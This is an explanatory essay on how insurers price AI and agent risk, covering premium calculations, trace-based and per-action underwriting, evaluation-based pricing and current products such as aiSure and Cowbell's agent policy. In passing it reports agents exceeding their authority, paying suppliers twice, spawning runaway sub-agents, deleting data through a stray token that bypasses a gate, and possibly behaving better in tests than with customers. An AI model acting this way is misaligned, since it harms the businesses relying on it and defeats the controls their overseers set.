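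An insurer may find strict liability easier to price than negligence. If the manufacturer pays whenever a defect injures somebody, the number of claims depends mainly on how often that happens, which testing can estimate. Under negligence, the insurer also has to predict how a court will judge the company's precautions, so two companies with the same failure rate can face very different bills.

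## How failure evidence becomes a premium

Suppose the retailer asks an insurer for two policies. Error cover would pay for the agent's wrong decisions, such as refunds to customers who had no right to them. Breach cover would pay if the gate failed and a thief emptied the company's account. The evidence for error cover is a sample of reviewed conversations, and for breach cover it is a proof about the gate.

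### Two premiums

The agent makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $200. The expected loss is

100,000 × 0.01 × $200 = $200,000 a year.

If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is $200 × √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $6,300. The total would fall between about $188,000 and $212,000 in 19 years out of 20.

The insurer doesn't know that the rate is exactly 1%, though. If the figure comes from 10 mistakes in 1,000 reviewed conversations, the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the expected loss lies between $100,000 and $360,000. This uncertainty matters far more than chance variation in losses. At $2 a review, checking another 9,000 conversations would cost $18,000 and, if the observed error rate stays at 1%, narrow the range to roughly $163,000 to $243,000.

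The breach cover applies to an account holding $5 million. The proof rules out the theft unless one of its assumptions is false, and the chance of that in a year is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is therefore between $50 and $50,000 a year. The top of this range is 1,000 times the bottom, compared with 3.6 times for the error cover. Testing can't narrow this range at a reasonable price, because showing that gates like this one fail less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 gate-years without a breach.

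The gap widens at renewal. After a year of error cover, the insurer has seen about 1,000 mistakes and knows the error rate to within about 6% of its value, provided the agent and its customers haven't changed. After a year of breach cover, it has almost certainly seen no breaches. If it began by thinking annual breach probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely, a year without a breach would lower the weight it gives to 1 in 100 only from 50% to 49.7%.

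The proof may still have lowered the risk a great deal. If a thief had a 1 in 20 chance of emptying the account without the gate, the expected loss would be $250,000, and the gate has cut it by at least 80%. The retailer should want the gate either way, but the insurer will find it hard to decide how much of the saving to pass on. If it charges $50,000, a retailer that has checked its gate thoroughly and estimates its expected loss at $50 will refuse, and the insurer will be left with retailers whose gates are worse.

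An insurer with such a wide range also can't settle on the middle of it. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to the 1 in 100 figure and a 90% chance to 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is

0.1 × $50,000 + 0.9 × $50 = $5,045,

and nearly all of it comes from the pessimistic figure. Evidence that the optimistic figure should be 1 in a million would hardly change the premium. An inspection for forgotten routes to the payment system, which might cut the 10% to 2%, would bring the expected loss down to about $1,050.

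### Charging for ambiguity

Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the probability of a loss, even if their best estimate is the same. Around 1990, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther tested this with a postal survey of several hundred American actuaries, who set a premium for cover against losses from a defective product. In one version, the chance of a loss was well established at 1 in 1,000, while in the other, 1 in 1,000 was only the experts' best estimate. The median premium for the uncertain version was about five times as high when losses were independent, and about ten times as high when they would all happen together.

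Kunreuther, Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros later put similar questions to underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk and on what terms. The scenarios included earthquake damage and leaks from underground tanks. When experts disagreed about the probability of a loss and its size was also uncertain, the underwriters set premiums roughly one and a half times as high as when both were known. The actuaries had wanted a much larger increase, so the surveys don't give a general figure for the loading. Because these were questionnaires, respondents also lost no business by naming too high a premium.

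Such a loading makes sense because uncertainty about the agent's error rate makes the insurer's annual results more variable. It doesn't change the expected loss on a single policy, which is the same whether the error rate is known to be 1% or is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. But a range of 0.5% to 1.8% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33 percentage points, or $65,000 on the error cover, about ten times the $6,300 that comes from chance. Because the larger figure is parameter risk, selling more policies does little to reduce it. Competition is another reason for the loading. When five insurers price the breach cover from the same limited evidence, the retailer buys from the one with the lowest estimate, which is the one most likely to be too low.

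Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, build the uncertainty into the loss itself. Their total loss is

x = D × (l₁ + l₂),

where D is the number of people who use the system, l₁ is the loss per person from ordinary errors, which the company can reduce by working harder, and l₂ is the loss per person from behaviour nobody can yet foresee, which it can't reduce. They propose that the premium should fall as people learn more about AI and l₂ shrinks. On the error cover, l₁ is $2 per conversation. If l₂ starts at 60 cents, the retailer pays for $260,000 of expected losses, and if experience brings it down to 10 cents, for $210,000.

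The split shows the buyer how much of the premium pays for ignorance. But Ge and Zhu assume that everyone knows the probability distribution of the unforeseeable part. An insurer that knew it would have no ambiguity to charge for, and the model gives no way to calculate the 60 cents.

### Credibility weighting

Actuaries have a standard way to use scarce data, called credibility. They take a weighted average of what the policyholder's own record shows and what is normal for similar policyholders:

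estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate.

One traditional rule gives a record full weight, Z = 1, once it contains 1,082 claims, because a count that large has a 90% chance of being within 5% of its long-run average. With a smaller number of claims, n, the weight is √(n/1,082).

Suppose similar agents get 2% of decisions wrong. The retailer's sample contains only 10 mistakes, so its 1% rate gets a weight of about 0.1. The estimated error rate is then 1.9%, for an expected loss of $381,000. After a year with 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, the weight is 0.96, the estimate is 1.04% and the expected loss is about $208,000, which gives the retailer a large discount.

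The same rule gives the breach cover a weight of zero for as long as nothing goes wrong. A more modern formula, which Hans Bühlmann developed in the 1960s, gives credit for clean years:

Z = n/(n + K),

where n is the number of years and K is the ordinary year-to-year variance of one risk divided by the variance between risks. If gates fail on average once in 1,000 years, and the failure probability varies between gates with a standard deviation of the same size, K is about 1,000. A gate with one clean year gets a weight of about 0.001, so practically the whole premium depends on the group rate. For fire insurance, that rate comes from decades of claims. For payment gates nobody has measured it, and the 1 in 1,000 here is invented.

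### Tail-based pricing with a required threshold

Researchers have proposed several ways to price AI risks from technical data instead of claims. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) deals with systems that make yes-or-no decisions from a score, such as software that flags mammograms for a closer look. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags every image that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer cancers, but more healthy women are sent for further tests.

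Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki choose the threshold that minimises conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss in the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. At the best threshold, the probability that a borderline image shows cancer is

K/(K + L),

where K is the cost of false alarms and L the cost of missed cancers in those worst outcomes. In their screening example, a missed cancer costs 82 times as much as a false alarm in the worst outcomes, so the software should flag any image with a cancer probability above 1/83, or 1.2%. Software that simply maximises accuracy ignores costs and flags an image only if cancer is more likely than not.

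The insurer makes the recommended threshold a condition of cover. It can check compliance from a signed configuration file and logs that record the score and threshold for each decision, and it can refuse claims from decisions made at any other setting. This is a hard limit in support of a statistical estimate. Ordinary code applies the threshold in every case, and the insurer estimates how often the software errs at that setting. The premium is

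(1 + μ) × E[C] + r × (CVaR[C] − E[C]).

C is what the insurer pays in the year, after policy limits, and E[C] is its expected value. The loading μ, set at 15%, covers costs and profit. The rate r, set at 6%, is what the insurer pays for the capital it holds against a bad year.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki had no court records of claims against such software, so they generated 1,000 cost scenarios from malpractice statistics and treatment costs. They assumed that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. The screening service reads 50,000 mammograms a year, of which 0.8% show cancer. At the required threshold, it flags 15.9% of women and finds 67% of the cancers. With limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, the insurer expects to pay about $1.1 million a year and charges a premium of about $1.3 million.

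The accuracy-maximising threshold has a CVaR 77% higher in screening and 297% higher in a second setting, where doctors already suspect cancer. The screening comparison is weaker than it sounds because no hospital would use that threshold. It flags only 0.01% of women, or about five in 50,000, because calling almost everybody healthy is 99% accurate when cancer is rare. The threshold that minimises expected loss is a more realistic comparison, and its CVaR is 51% higher in screening and 74% higher in the second setting.

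The requirement would leave a screening firm that already minimises expected loss worse off by 4.2% of its CVaR, or roughly $0.9 million a year, because the extra false alarms cost more than the reduction in tail risk is worth to it. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore suggest letting such firms choose among thresholds at different premiums. The gains they find for other firms depend heavily on capital relief. They assume that a firm holds capital of four times its CVaR and may hold less once it is insured. They take both assumptions from banking rules because no capital rule for AI liability exists. A software company that holds no such capital would get the protection but little of the calculated gain.

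The formula also applies to the retailer's two policies if each stands alone and has no limits. The figures below use the same μ, r and 5% tail.

| Policy | Failure probability | Expected loss | Average of worst 5% | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error cover | 0.5% per decision | $100,000 | $109,000 | $116,000 |
| Error cover | 1% per decision | $200,000 | $213,000 | $231,000 |
| Error cover | 1.8% per decision | $360,000 | $377,000 | $415,000 |
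| Breach cover | 1 in 100,000 a year | $50 | $1,000 | $115 |
| Breach cover | 1 in 1,000 a year | $5,000 | $100,000 | $11,450 |
| Breach cover | 1 in 100 a year | $50,000 | $1 million | $114,500 |

Under the formula, the premium is about 2.3 times the expected loss for the breach cover and about 1.15 times for the error cover. The higher multiple is reasonable because a $5 million loss takes more capital to support. But the formula doesn't narrow the thousandfold range. The premium for a rare loss is proportional to its probability, so an insurer that doesn't know the probability can't calculate the premium. The choice of tail matters as much. If the insurer looked at the worst 0.1% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, the 1 in 1,000 risk would cost about $305,000 to insure on its own.

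The method also assumes that the data and costs stay stable during the policy, apart from a gradual loss of accuracy. If the screening software's ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue falls by about 45% a year, the best time to retrain it and renew the policy is after 11.5 months. If that ability falls by about 10% a year, the best time is after about two years. Adjusting the threshold in the meantime never brings the tail risk back to its starting level. The method needs a score and a threshold, which an agent that writes its own replies and chooses its own actions doesn't have.

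### Premiums from recorded actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, published in June 2026, proposes trace-economic underwriting, an underwriting method for agents. A trace is the record of everything an agent did during a task, including each message and tool use. The insured unit is one episode, meaning one customer, one task and one trace. The same deletion might cost nothing in a test environment and millions in a bank.

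Software sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money, and scores it for irreversibility, the amount it could damage, uncertainty, how late it comes in the task and how clearly one could blame the agent for the result. Irreversibility multiplies a weighted sum of the other scores, so an action that only reads data can't add to the risk. The method then combines the average action score with the average of the highest ones, and a formula with two fitted numbers turns the result into a claim probability p. The expected payment is

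L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)],

where v is how attributable the loss is to the agent, ρ the share that the customer keeps, S the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the limit. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, v is 0.9, ρ is 10%, the loss is $30,000, the deductible is $5,000 and the limit is $50,000. Then L is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $25,000, or $20.25. The premium adds a percentage for costs and a charge based on CVaR.

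The operator can use the same number to decide when to involve a person. If a review costs $8 and prevents 80% of such losses, it reduces the expected loss by $16.20 and is worth doing. At a claim probability of 1 in 5,000, it would reduce the expected loss by only $3.24, so the agent should go ahead alone.

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes, premiums based on traces differed from the expected loss by $569 on average, while a single flat price for the product differed by $17,700. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, intervening when the trace looked dangerous cut CVaR by 72%.

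These results are weaker evidence about real losses than the dollar figures suggest. The paper's own rules assigned the losses, both in the simulation and for the coding traces, which gave the method an inherent advantage over a price that ignored the rules' inputs. Experts accepted 295 of 300 assigned losses unchanged, so the rules look sensible to experts, but that doesn't show that customers would claim those amounts. Against actual outcomes on 5,000 coding tasks, the risk score ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the raw sequences reached 68%. The paper argues for its own score because a claims adjuster can see which action raised the price. That is a fair reason, but neither signal is strong. In customer service, failures can even score lower than successes, because an agent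 may fail when the shop's rules stop it from acting at all.

The paper's most useful result for insurers is a theorem about how many episodes they need before trace-based prices beat flat ones. That number grows in proportion to the number of possible trace features, which is at most the number of features recorded per step times the maximum number of steps. A refund agent with 10 features recorded per step and a 20-step limit has at most 200 trace features. An unrestricted agent has no such maximum, so no amount of data is certain to be enough. Besides preventing losses, permissions and step limits therefore help insurers by making episodes comparable. The theorem assumes that episodes are independent and come from an unchanging source, so an insurer may have to start collecting data again after a model update.

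### Pricing each action before it happens

A premium based on past traces can't stop a bad payment today. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a gate that calculates a toll for each action before allowing it. The insurer and the operator agree on a reserve budget for a period. The toll is a cautious estimate of how much worse the action could turn out than a safe alternative written into the contract. If the remaining budget covers the toll, the gate allows the action and deducts the toll from the budget. Otherwise, it carries out the safe alternative.

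Chen sorts actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding a record and making a payment up to a fixed cap carry no toll. The other four classes have safe alternatives for when the reserve can't cover the toll. Instead of changing existing data, the system shows what would have changed, and instead of deleting data, it records the request. Payments above the cap, and anything that commits the company to an outsider, wait for a person to approve them. If the retailer's daily reserve is $500 and each large payment carries a $60 toll, eight go through and the ninth waits for approval because only $20 of the reserve is left.

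Chen sets the tolls with a conformal method, which uses past cases to calculate a cautious margin. He divides the permitted chance of error among the steps. For example, if the total allowance is 5% over 50 actions, each toll can have a 0.1% chance of being too low, and the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%.

The paper measures the share of an agent's consequential actions that the gate allows at each level of reserve, which it calls the authority frontier. The reserve needed to release half of these actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22, across four settings (a database, a refund desk, and recorded retail and airline tasks). In a live test, three language models proposed changes to a real database. At a low budget, the gate prevented losses from all three, but the models differed in how often they retried after a refusal. An insurer could reasonably charge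 more for a model that retries more, because each attempt is another chance for the gate to fail.

The scheme charges the retailer no toll on small payments. Wrong refunds of $499 under a $500 cap would leave the reserve untouched, however many there were, so the retailer would still need error cover, priced from a sample, for these frequent small losses. For large losses, the tolls depend on past cases, which are unlikely to include a $5 million theft. Chen also didn't test how the results change with the cap, and two of the four settings replay old recordings, in which the agent can't react to a refusal. The toll also doesn't apply to an action that bypasses the gate, as the PocketOS agent's deletion would have done with its stray token.

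### Evaluation scores as actuarial data

Trout and colleagues have a simpler proposal, which insurers could adopt with the tools they already have. In July 2026 they suggested using the results of technical tests as "quasi-actuarial data", in place of the claims history that AI agents lack. Tests under expected conditions supply the probability of failure. Deliberate attacks show how large a loss can get. The number of calls to the language model measures how much the policyholder uses it, much as a device in a van records miles. Their premium is

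(severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

The system factor adjusts for design and safeguards, the sector factor for the line of business, and the accumulation factor for losses that affect many policyholders at once.

Insurers have good reasons to rely on tests. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their instructions and guardrails, and an industry average would hide the difference. Tests also describe the current system, while claims describe one the developer may have replaced. The length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a three-year-old claims table would describe a different technology.

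Trying the formula on the error cover reveals a trap. The first three factors give $200 × 0.01 × 100,000 = $200,000. Suppose the insurer takes 20% off for good safeguards and 10% off because retail is a low-risk sector, adds 10% for accumulation and allows a 10% profit margin. The premium is

$200,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.1 / 0.9 = $176,000,

which is less than the expected loss. If the safeguards were running during the test, the 1% error rate already includes their effect, and the $200 already reflects the fact that this is a shop. The discounts count the same good news twice. An insurer should apply them only to risks that the tests didn't measure.

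The formula has no term for the size of the test, either. An agent with 10 mistakes in 1,000 conversations would get the same premium as one with 1,000 in 100,000, although the insurer knows far more about the second. A credibility weight would fix that. A harder problem is that the insurer pays for claims, and a test doesn't measure how many errors lead to one. In the mammography example, only one missed cancer in 50 led to a payment. An agent may also behave better in tests than with real customers.

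Insurers could measure the combined effect of these differences. Suppose an insurer tests the agents of 50 retailers, predicts 50,000 costly errors in the coming year and then receives claims for 70,000. It can multiply next year's predictions by 1.4. The method works if this ratio changes more slowly than the agents do, which is plausible for ordinary mistakes but doubtful for attacks. Until an insurer has compared its predictions with claims in this way, a test score deserves more weight than a questionnaire and much less than a claims record. Four of the paper's contributors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in treating AI risks as measurable.

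The proposal is weaker for deterministic safeguards. Trout and colleagues say that underwriters should give a bigger discount for CaMeL, which separates data from commands, than for filters that a clever attacker can fool. That order is right, but underwriters can't use a test score to set the size of the discount. An agent that passes 1,000 attacks because of its architecture gets the same score as one that passes them because its filter recognized those particular attacks. Insurers have some precedent for pricing safeguards directly. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

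### The nuclear estimates

Nuclear insurers had to price reactor accidents with hardly any accidents to learn from, and Trout and colleagues cite them as proof that it can be done. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the evidence. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The 1975 Rasmussen Report, commissioned by the US government, estimated once in 20,000. In 1992 a retrospective study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared such estimates with the actual record, and the insurers' figure turned out to be closer.

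If an insurer charges $250,000 a year for cover that pays $100 million after a serious accident, and nothing else is in the premium, it must think the chance is about 1 in 400. But premiums also include loadings, which are charges on top of the expected loss. An insurer that believed the chance was 1 in 2,000 and charged five times the expected loss, as the actuaries in the survey did for uncertain risks, would appear to believe it was 1 in 400. The insurers may have been right partly because they charged extra for uncertainty. The 1981 study also came out two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the premiums may have reflected an accident that the Rasmussen Report could not have taken into account.

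Even so, the comparison gives reason for caution about the breach cover. The Rasmussen Report calculated its estimate by adding up the probabilities of chains of component failures, much as the retailer might add up the chances that each assumption of its proof is false. Such a sum is too low if it omits a way to fail. An insurer that is given a figure of 1 in 100,000 calculated this way has good reason to load it heavily.

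The nuclear precedent supports a weaker conclusion than Trout and colleagues draw from it. American nuclear insurers work as a single pool, so they don't compete on price and can recover a large loss from many years of future premiums. They inspect each site and add surcharges for poor engineering. Policy limits protect them from the worst accidents, and after inflation the pool's maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957. Reactors also change slowly, whereas a retailer may replace the model behind its agent several times during one policy.

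Insurers have done much worse with risks they hadn't thought to price. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers took heavy losses from lockdowns they had not foreseen. The insurer of the retailer's gate can charge for every assumption listed in the proof, but it can charge for unlisted ones only through a general loading for surprises, and no test score or formula can determine how large that loading should be.

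## Insurance sold on measured AI performance

Some insurers already cover AI systems that they know will make mistakes. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, wrote its first policy of this sort in 2018 for a fraud detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now sells the cover as aiSure. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that few companies bought it at first, and that Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021 after business picked up.

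### How aiSure works

Cover for a seller is based on a performance guarantee, the seller's promise that its AI system will reach a stated accuracy. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that sells aiSure cover, gives examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A seller might guarantee that its fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions, that its factory inspection system will find 95% of defects, or that its valuation model will come within 10% of a property's sale price. If the system falls short, the seller owes its customers compensation, and the insurer pays it.

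Munich Re first checks whether the promise is realistic by comparing the model's past predictions with what actually happened. It also examines how the seller built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. Michael Berger, who ran its AI insurance team, told Computer Weekly that the approach comes from reinsurance, where Munich Re already models how far an insurer's claims may stray from the insurer's own forecast. Berger told Emerj that for an AI system, Munich Re estimates the probability distribution of the accuracy measure and sets the threshold from that.

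*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Munich Re and Oxford, describes one way to estimate the failure probability of models that predict a number. It uses conformal prediction, which is related to the method for tuning the refund agent's cut-off. Suppose 39 of a valuation model's last 999 predictions missed the sale price by more than 10%. The simplest form of the method adds one mistaken prediction to the record, so the estimate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Singh and colleagues prove that, for exchangeable cases, their estimate is not lower than the true failure probability, so it errs in the insurer's favour.

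The insurer then writes the threshold into the policy, and the parties compare new predictions with outcomes. The policy pays when measured performance falls below the threshold, whether or not anyone was careless. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) likens this to parametric insurance, which pays when an agreed measurement, such as wind speed, crosses a set level. Claims can therefore settle quickly. Mosaic offers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover, and leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies.

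Measuring performance is simple for fraud detection, because customers complain about payments they didn't make. It is harder for TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric car batteries and whose predictions aiSure backs, according to Carrier Management (2022). To check a battery by hand, a manufacturer has to take it out of the car, which is slow and expensive. Someone still has to do this for some batteries to find out whether the predictions were wrong.

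### Known errors and fortuity

Insurers generally cover only losses that are accidental from the policyholder's point of view, a requirement called fortuity. A seller that promises a 2% error rate expects some errors, so the resulting losses may not seem accidental.

Suppose the developer of the refund agent promises the retailer that at most 2% of the agent's decisions will be wrong. With the same 100,000 decisions a year and $200 a mistake as before, the retailer loses $400,000 a year at exactly 2%. It knew about this cost when it bought the agent and can allow for it in its prices, as shops do for shoplifting. If the observed rate is 3.5%, the 3,500 mistakes cost $700,000. Under the guarantee, the developer owes the retailer the extra $300,000, and the insurer pays it.

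Nobody knew at the start of the year whether the error rate would exceed the threshold. Suppose the insurer's tests show an average error rate of 1.6%, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points because the mix of complaints changes. If the variation follows a bell curve, the threshold determines how accidental the insured loss is.

| Threshold | Chance that the policy pays in a year | Expected payment |
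|---|---|---|
| 0 (every error) | Practically certain | $320,000 |
| 1% | 98% | $121,000 |
| 1.6% | 50% | $24,000 |
| 2% | 9% | $2,500 |

With a threshold of 1%, the developer's premium would mostly come back to it as payouts for expected errors, minus the insurer's costs, whereas a threshold of 2% protects it against a bad year that will probably not happen. Expected errors are an ordinary business expense, and only the unexpected excess is insurable. A developer that promised 2% while knowing that its agent erred 3.5% of the time would be insuring an expected loss, and the insurer tests the model partly to avoid such customers.

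An error rate of 3.5% is more than six standard deviations above the average, so the cause is almost certainly a change in conditions rather than ordinary variation. In slides for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), Munich Re separates a change in the inputs from a change in the right answers. For example, customers might start to complain about a new product, or the shop might change its refund terms so that the old answer to the same complaint is now wrong. If there is a 5% chance each year that such a change pushes the error rate to 3.5%, the expected payment rises by 0.05 × $300,000, or $15,000. That is six times the $2,500 for ordinary variation, and tests on past data are little help in estimating it.

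Claims have come from both sources. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024), Berger describes a fraud model that happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained. In another claim, the data changed, the client's monitoring did not detect the change quickly enough, and restoring the model's performance took a couple of months. He had not seen a loss caused by a data scientist's mistake.

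The contract also needs to state whether the insurer pays only for errors above the threshold or for every error once the rate passes it. If it paid for every error, the developer would receive nothing for 2,000 mistakes and about $400,000 for 2,001, so the two sides would have reason to dispute a single refund. Munich Re describes aiSure as protection against "excessive losses", which suggests that it pays only for the excess. But in its example of a model guaranteed to catch 99% of fraud, the payout equals "the losses incurred", which could mean either.

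### Cover from the first error

Some aiSure policies have no allowance for expected errors. Berger says a policy can cover every error, starting with the first. Munich Re gives the example of a guarantee that a model will catch every fraudulent transaction, with a payment for each one it misses. Such a policy seems to insure against losses that are certain to occur, since no fraud detector catches everything.

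Each missed fraud is still an accident, even though the seller knows that some will occur. A car rental company can likewise insure its cars knowing that customers will dent some of them. Insurance is more useful when the total loss is harder to predict. If a model misses two frauds a year on average and each costs $500,000, the average annual loss is $1 million and the standard deviation, for independent misses, is about $700,000. A small software company would be wise to insure against that. The refund agent's 2,000 mistakes cost $400,000 with a standard deviation of about $9,000, so insuring all of them would mean paying a premium slightly higher than a predictable loss.

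The choice of trigger also affects whether an isolated mistake is covered. A policy that covers every error might have paid for the chatbot's wrong answer to Jake Moffatt. A policy with a threshold would not have paid unless the chatbot's overall error rate exceeded that threshold.

Sellers also want guarantees because they help win customers. Stefano Cavalieri of iTOO, which sells aiSure in South Africa, says in IT-Online's *iTOO partners with Munich Re on AI performance insurance* (2026) that a small AI company trying to win over a bank finds it hard to prove its model's performance upfront, and that the guarantee helps it close the sale. Munich Re goes further and asks why buyers should run long trials "when the outcome is insured". A bank still has reason to run a trial, because it might show that the model is wrong for the bank's customers, while the guarantee only repays money, up to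 its limit.

### Munich Re's view of error

Michael von Gablenz, who now heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, says in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) that the risk of errors "cannot be fully avoided in any technical way". Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* makes the same claim about wrong decisions by AI systems generally. Munich Re profits when companies believe this, because it sells cover for the remaining errors. The claim is still right for the systems Munich Re mostly insures. A fraud detector, for example, has to infer a stranger's intentions from a few facts about a payment, and when two payments have identical records, one may be fraudulent and the other legitimate.

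Von Gablenz's claim is about a model's errors and doesn't extend to losses that a hard limit outside the model can prevent. Munich Re's customers need insurance mainly for the remaining losses.

Generated text is harder to insure than fraud detection because people disagree about what counts as a wrong answer. *Insuring Generative AI*, a Munich Re white paper, asks developers to test the model on one specified task, define errors precisely, and restrict the topics and format of users' requests. If the application runs on another company's model, Munich Re may pause the policy, move the threshold or raise the fee when that model gets worse. In the refund example, moving the threshold from 2% to 3.5% would leave the developer to pay the $300,000 excess. A buyer should find out how much notice the insurer has to give, because an update by the company hosting the model is among the most likely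 causes of a sudden rise in errors.

### Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and HSB

Other insurers cover legal claims over AI errors and look at different evidence. Armilla began by offering warranties on the performance of AI products and launched liability insurance through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in April 2025. It tests a model for weaknesses before agreeing to cover it, and checks the customer's risk management against international standards. It does not cover mental health applications or anything related to medical diagnosis. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, reports that Armilla has done more than 500 evaluations.

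The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells a certificate and then insurance. Audits under its standard, AIUC-1, put a system through thousands of simulated attacks. The insurer Beazley backs the policies, and the first publicly named customer is ElevenLabs, which generates artificial voices. Testudo instead relies on records of lawsuits over AI. Those records can show which types of company get sued and what the suits cost, but they don't measure how often a particular agent errs, and Proeve says the dataset is still limited.

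Proeve objects that an insurer's own test results can't be independent. The objection is weaker when the tester pays the claims, because the tester then loses money if it passes a bad model. It is stronger when a company earns fees from certificates and policies while another insurer bears most of the losses. AIUC's customers should therefore want to know how much of each claim AIUC pays.

HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary that has insured and inspected boilers since the 1860s, sells an AI liability policy for small businesses. Testing each customer's model would rarely make sense in that market. If a shop pays $1,000 a year and a proper test costs $20,000, the insurer would need 20 years of premiums to pay for it. Insurers of small businesses have to rely on cheaper evidence, such as what the business does and which tools it uses, and spread the errors in their risk estimates across many customers.

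Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods are "not fit" for underwriting. The criticism is fair for open-ended agents, whose test results change with the questions, the grader and the model version. It applies much less to a fraud detector with three years of predictions and known outcomes.

### Cowbell's policy for agents

Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, plans to start selling a policy on 1 January 2027 for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy covers an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or going outside established controls, as well as inaccurate output and manipulation by an attacker. The policy can pay for the business's own losses and for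 claims by others.

The trigger doesn't require an intruder, so it would probably suit a loss like PocketOS's better than ordinary cyber cover does. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes three scenarios from Cowbell. In one, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays suppliers twice, and one supplier goes into liquidation before returning the money. In another, an agent that prepares quotes gets stuck in a loop and keeps launching agents, while weak spending controls let the charges mount. In the third, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates.

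An agent can exceed its authority only if somebody has defined that authority. An agent that refunds $900 against a $500 limit has clearly done so. If the retailer never set a limit, it would have to argue that the refund was an inaccurate output. The cover for lost funds applies to losses from manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. A wrong refund of $300 that stays within every limit seems to be none of these, so the agent's ordinary mistakes might not qualify for this cover. In that case, Cowbell's policy would cover the failure of controls, and aiSure would cover an unusual number of errors within them.

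Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, so state regulators don't approve its wording and prices in advance. If a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally don't pay its claims. The launch reports give no dollar limits and describe what the cover "may" include. Leung and colleagues compared 26 AI insurance products and exclusions. They warn that public descriptions overstate the cover in the contracts, and they treat their own count of covered risks as an upper bound.

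| Cover | Main evidence | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| aiSure | Past predictions compared with outcomes | Performance below a threshold, or a single error |
| Armilla | Tests of the model and a review of risk management | Legal claims over AI errors |
| AIUC | An AIUC-1 audit with simulated attacks | Legal claims over AI errors |
| Testudo | Records of AI lawsuits | Legal claims over AI errors |
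| Cowbell | Monitoring, the agent's authority and governance | An AI incident |

### Do insurers reward hard limits or proofs?

The public descriptions of these products include no premium discount for a payment cap, a design such as CaMeL or a mathematical proof. Underwriters may still give such discounts privately, because they negotiate many commercial policies individually and rarely publish their rating rules. Munich Re says that the quality of the model and the stability of its performance, both measured by testing, determine the premium for aiSure.

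Hard limits affect whether a company can get cover. When Munich Re asks a developer to restrict the topics and format of requests, it is asking for a hard limit on inputs, because no test could be representative without one. Cowbell's underwriters assess observability, autonomy and governance, which amount to how a business monitors its agents, what the agents may do and who controls them. A retailer with a working gate should do well on autonomy, but Cowbell hasn't published how much difference that makes.

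Human approval can move a loss out of the AI policy. Cavalieri says that aiSure is for decisions that no human reviews. If an employee approves the AI's output, the loss belongs under professional indemnity insurance, which covers mistakes by people.

Munich Re comes closest to accepting a proof in its treatment of privacy. Differential privacy is a training method that adds random noise so that the finished model depends only slightly on any one person's data. In its basic form, it guarantees that

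P(outcome with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it),

where ε is a number that the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1, an outcome that has a 1% chance without the record has at most about a 1.1% chance with it. The white paper offers insurance on the basis of such probabilities, once the insurer and the customer agree on a definition of a violation that is narrower than the law's. The proof would give the insurer a number to price, which a proof about the retailer's gate does not.

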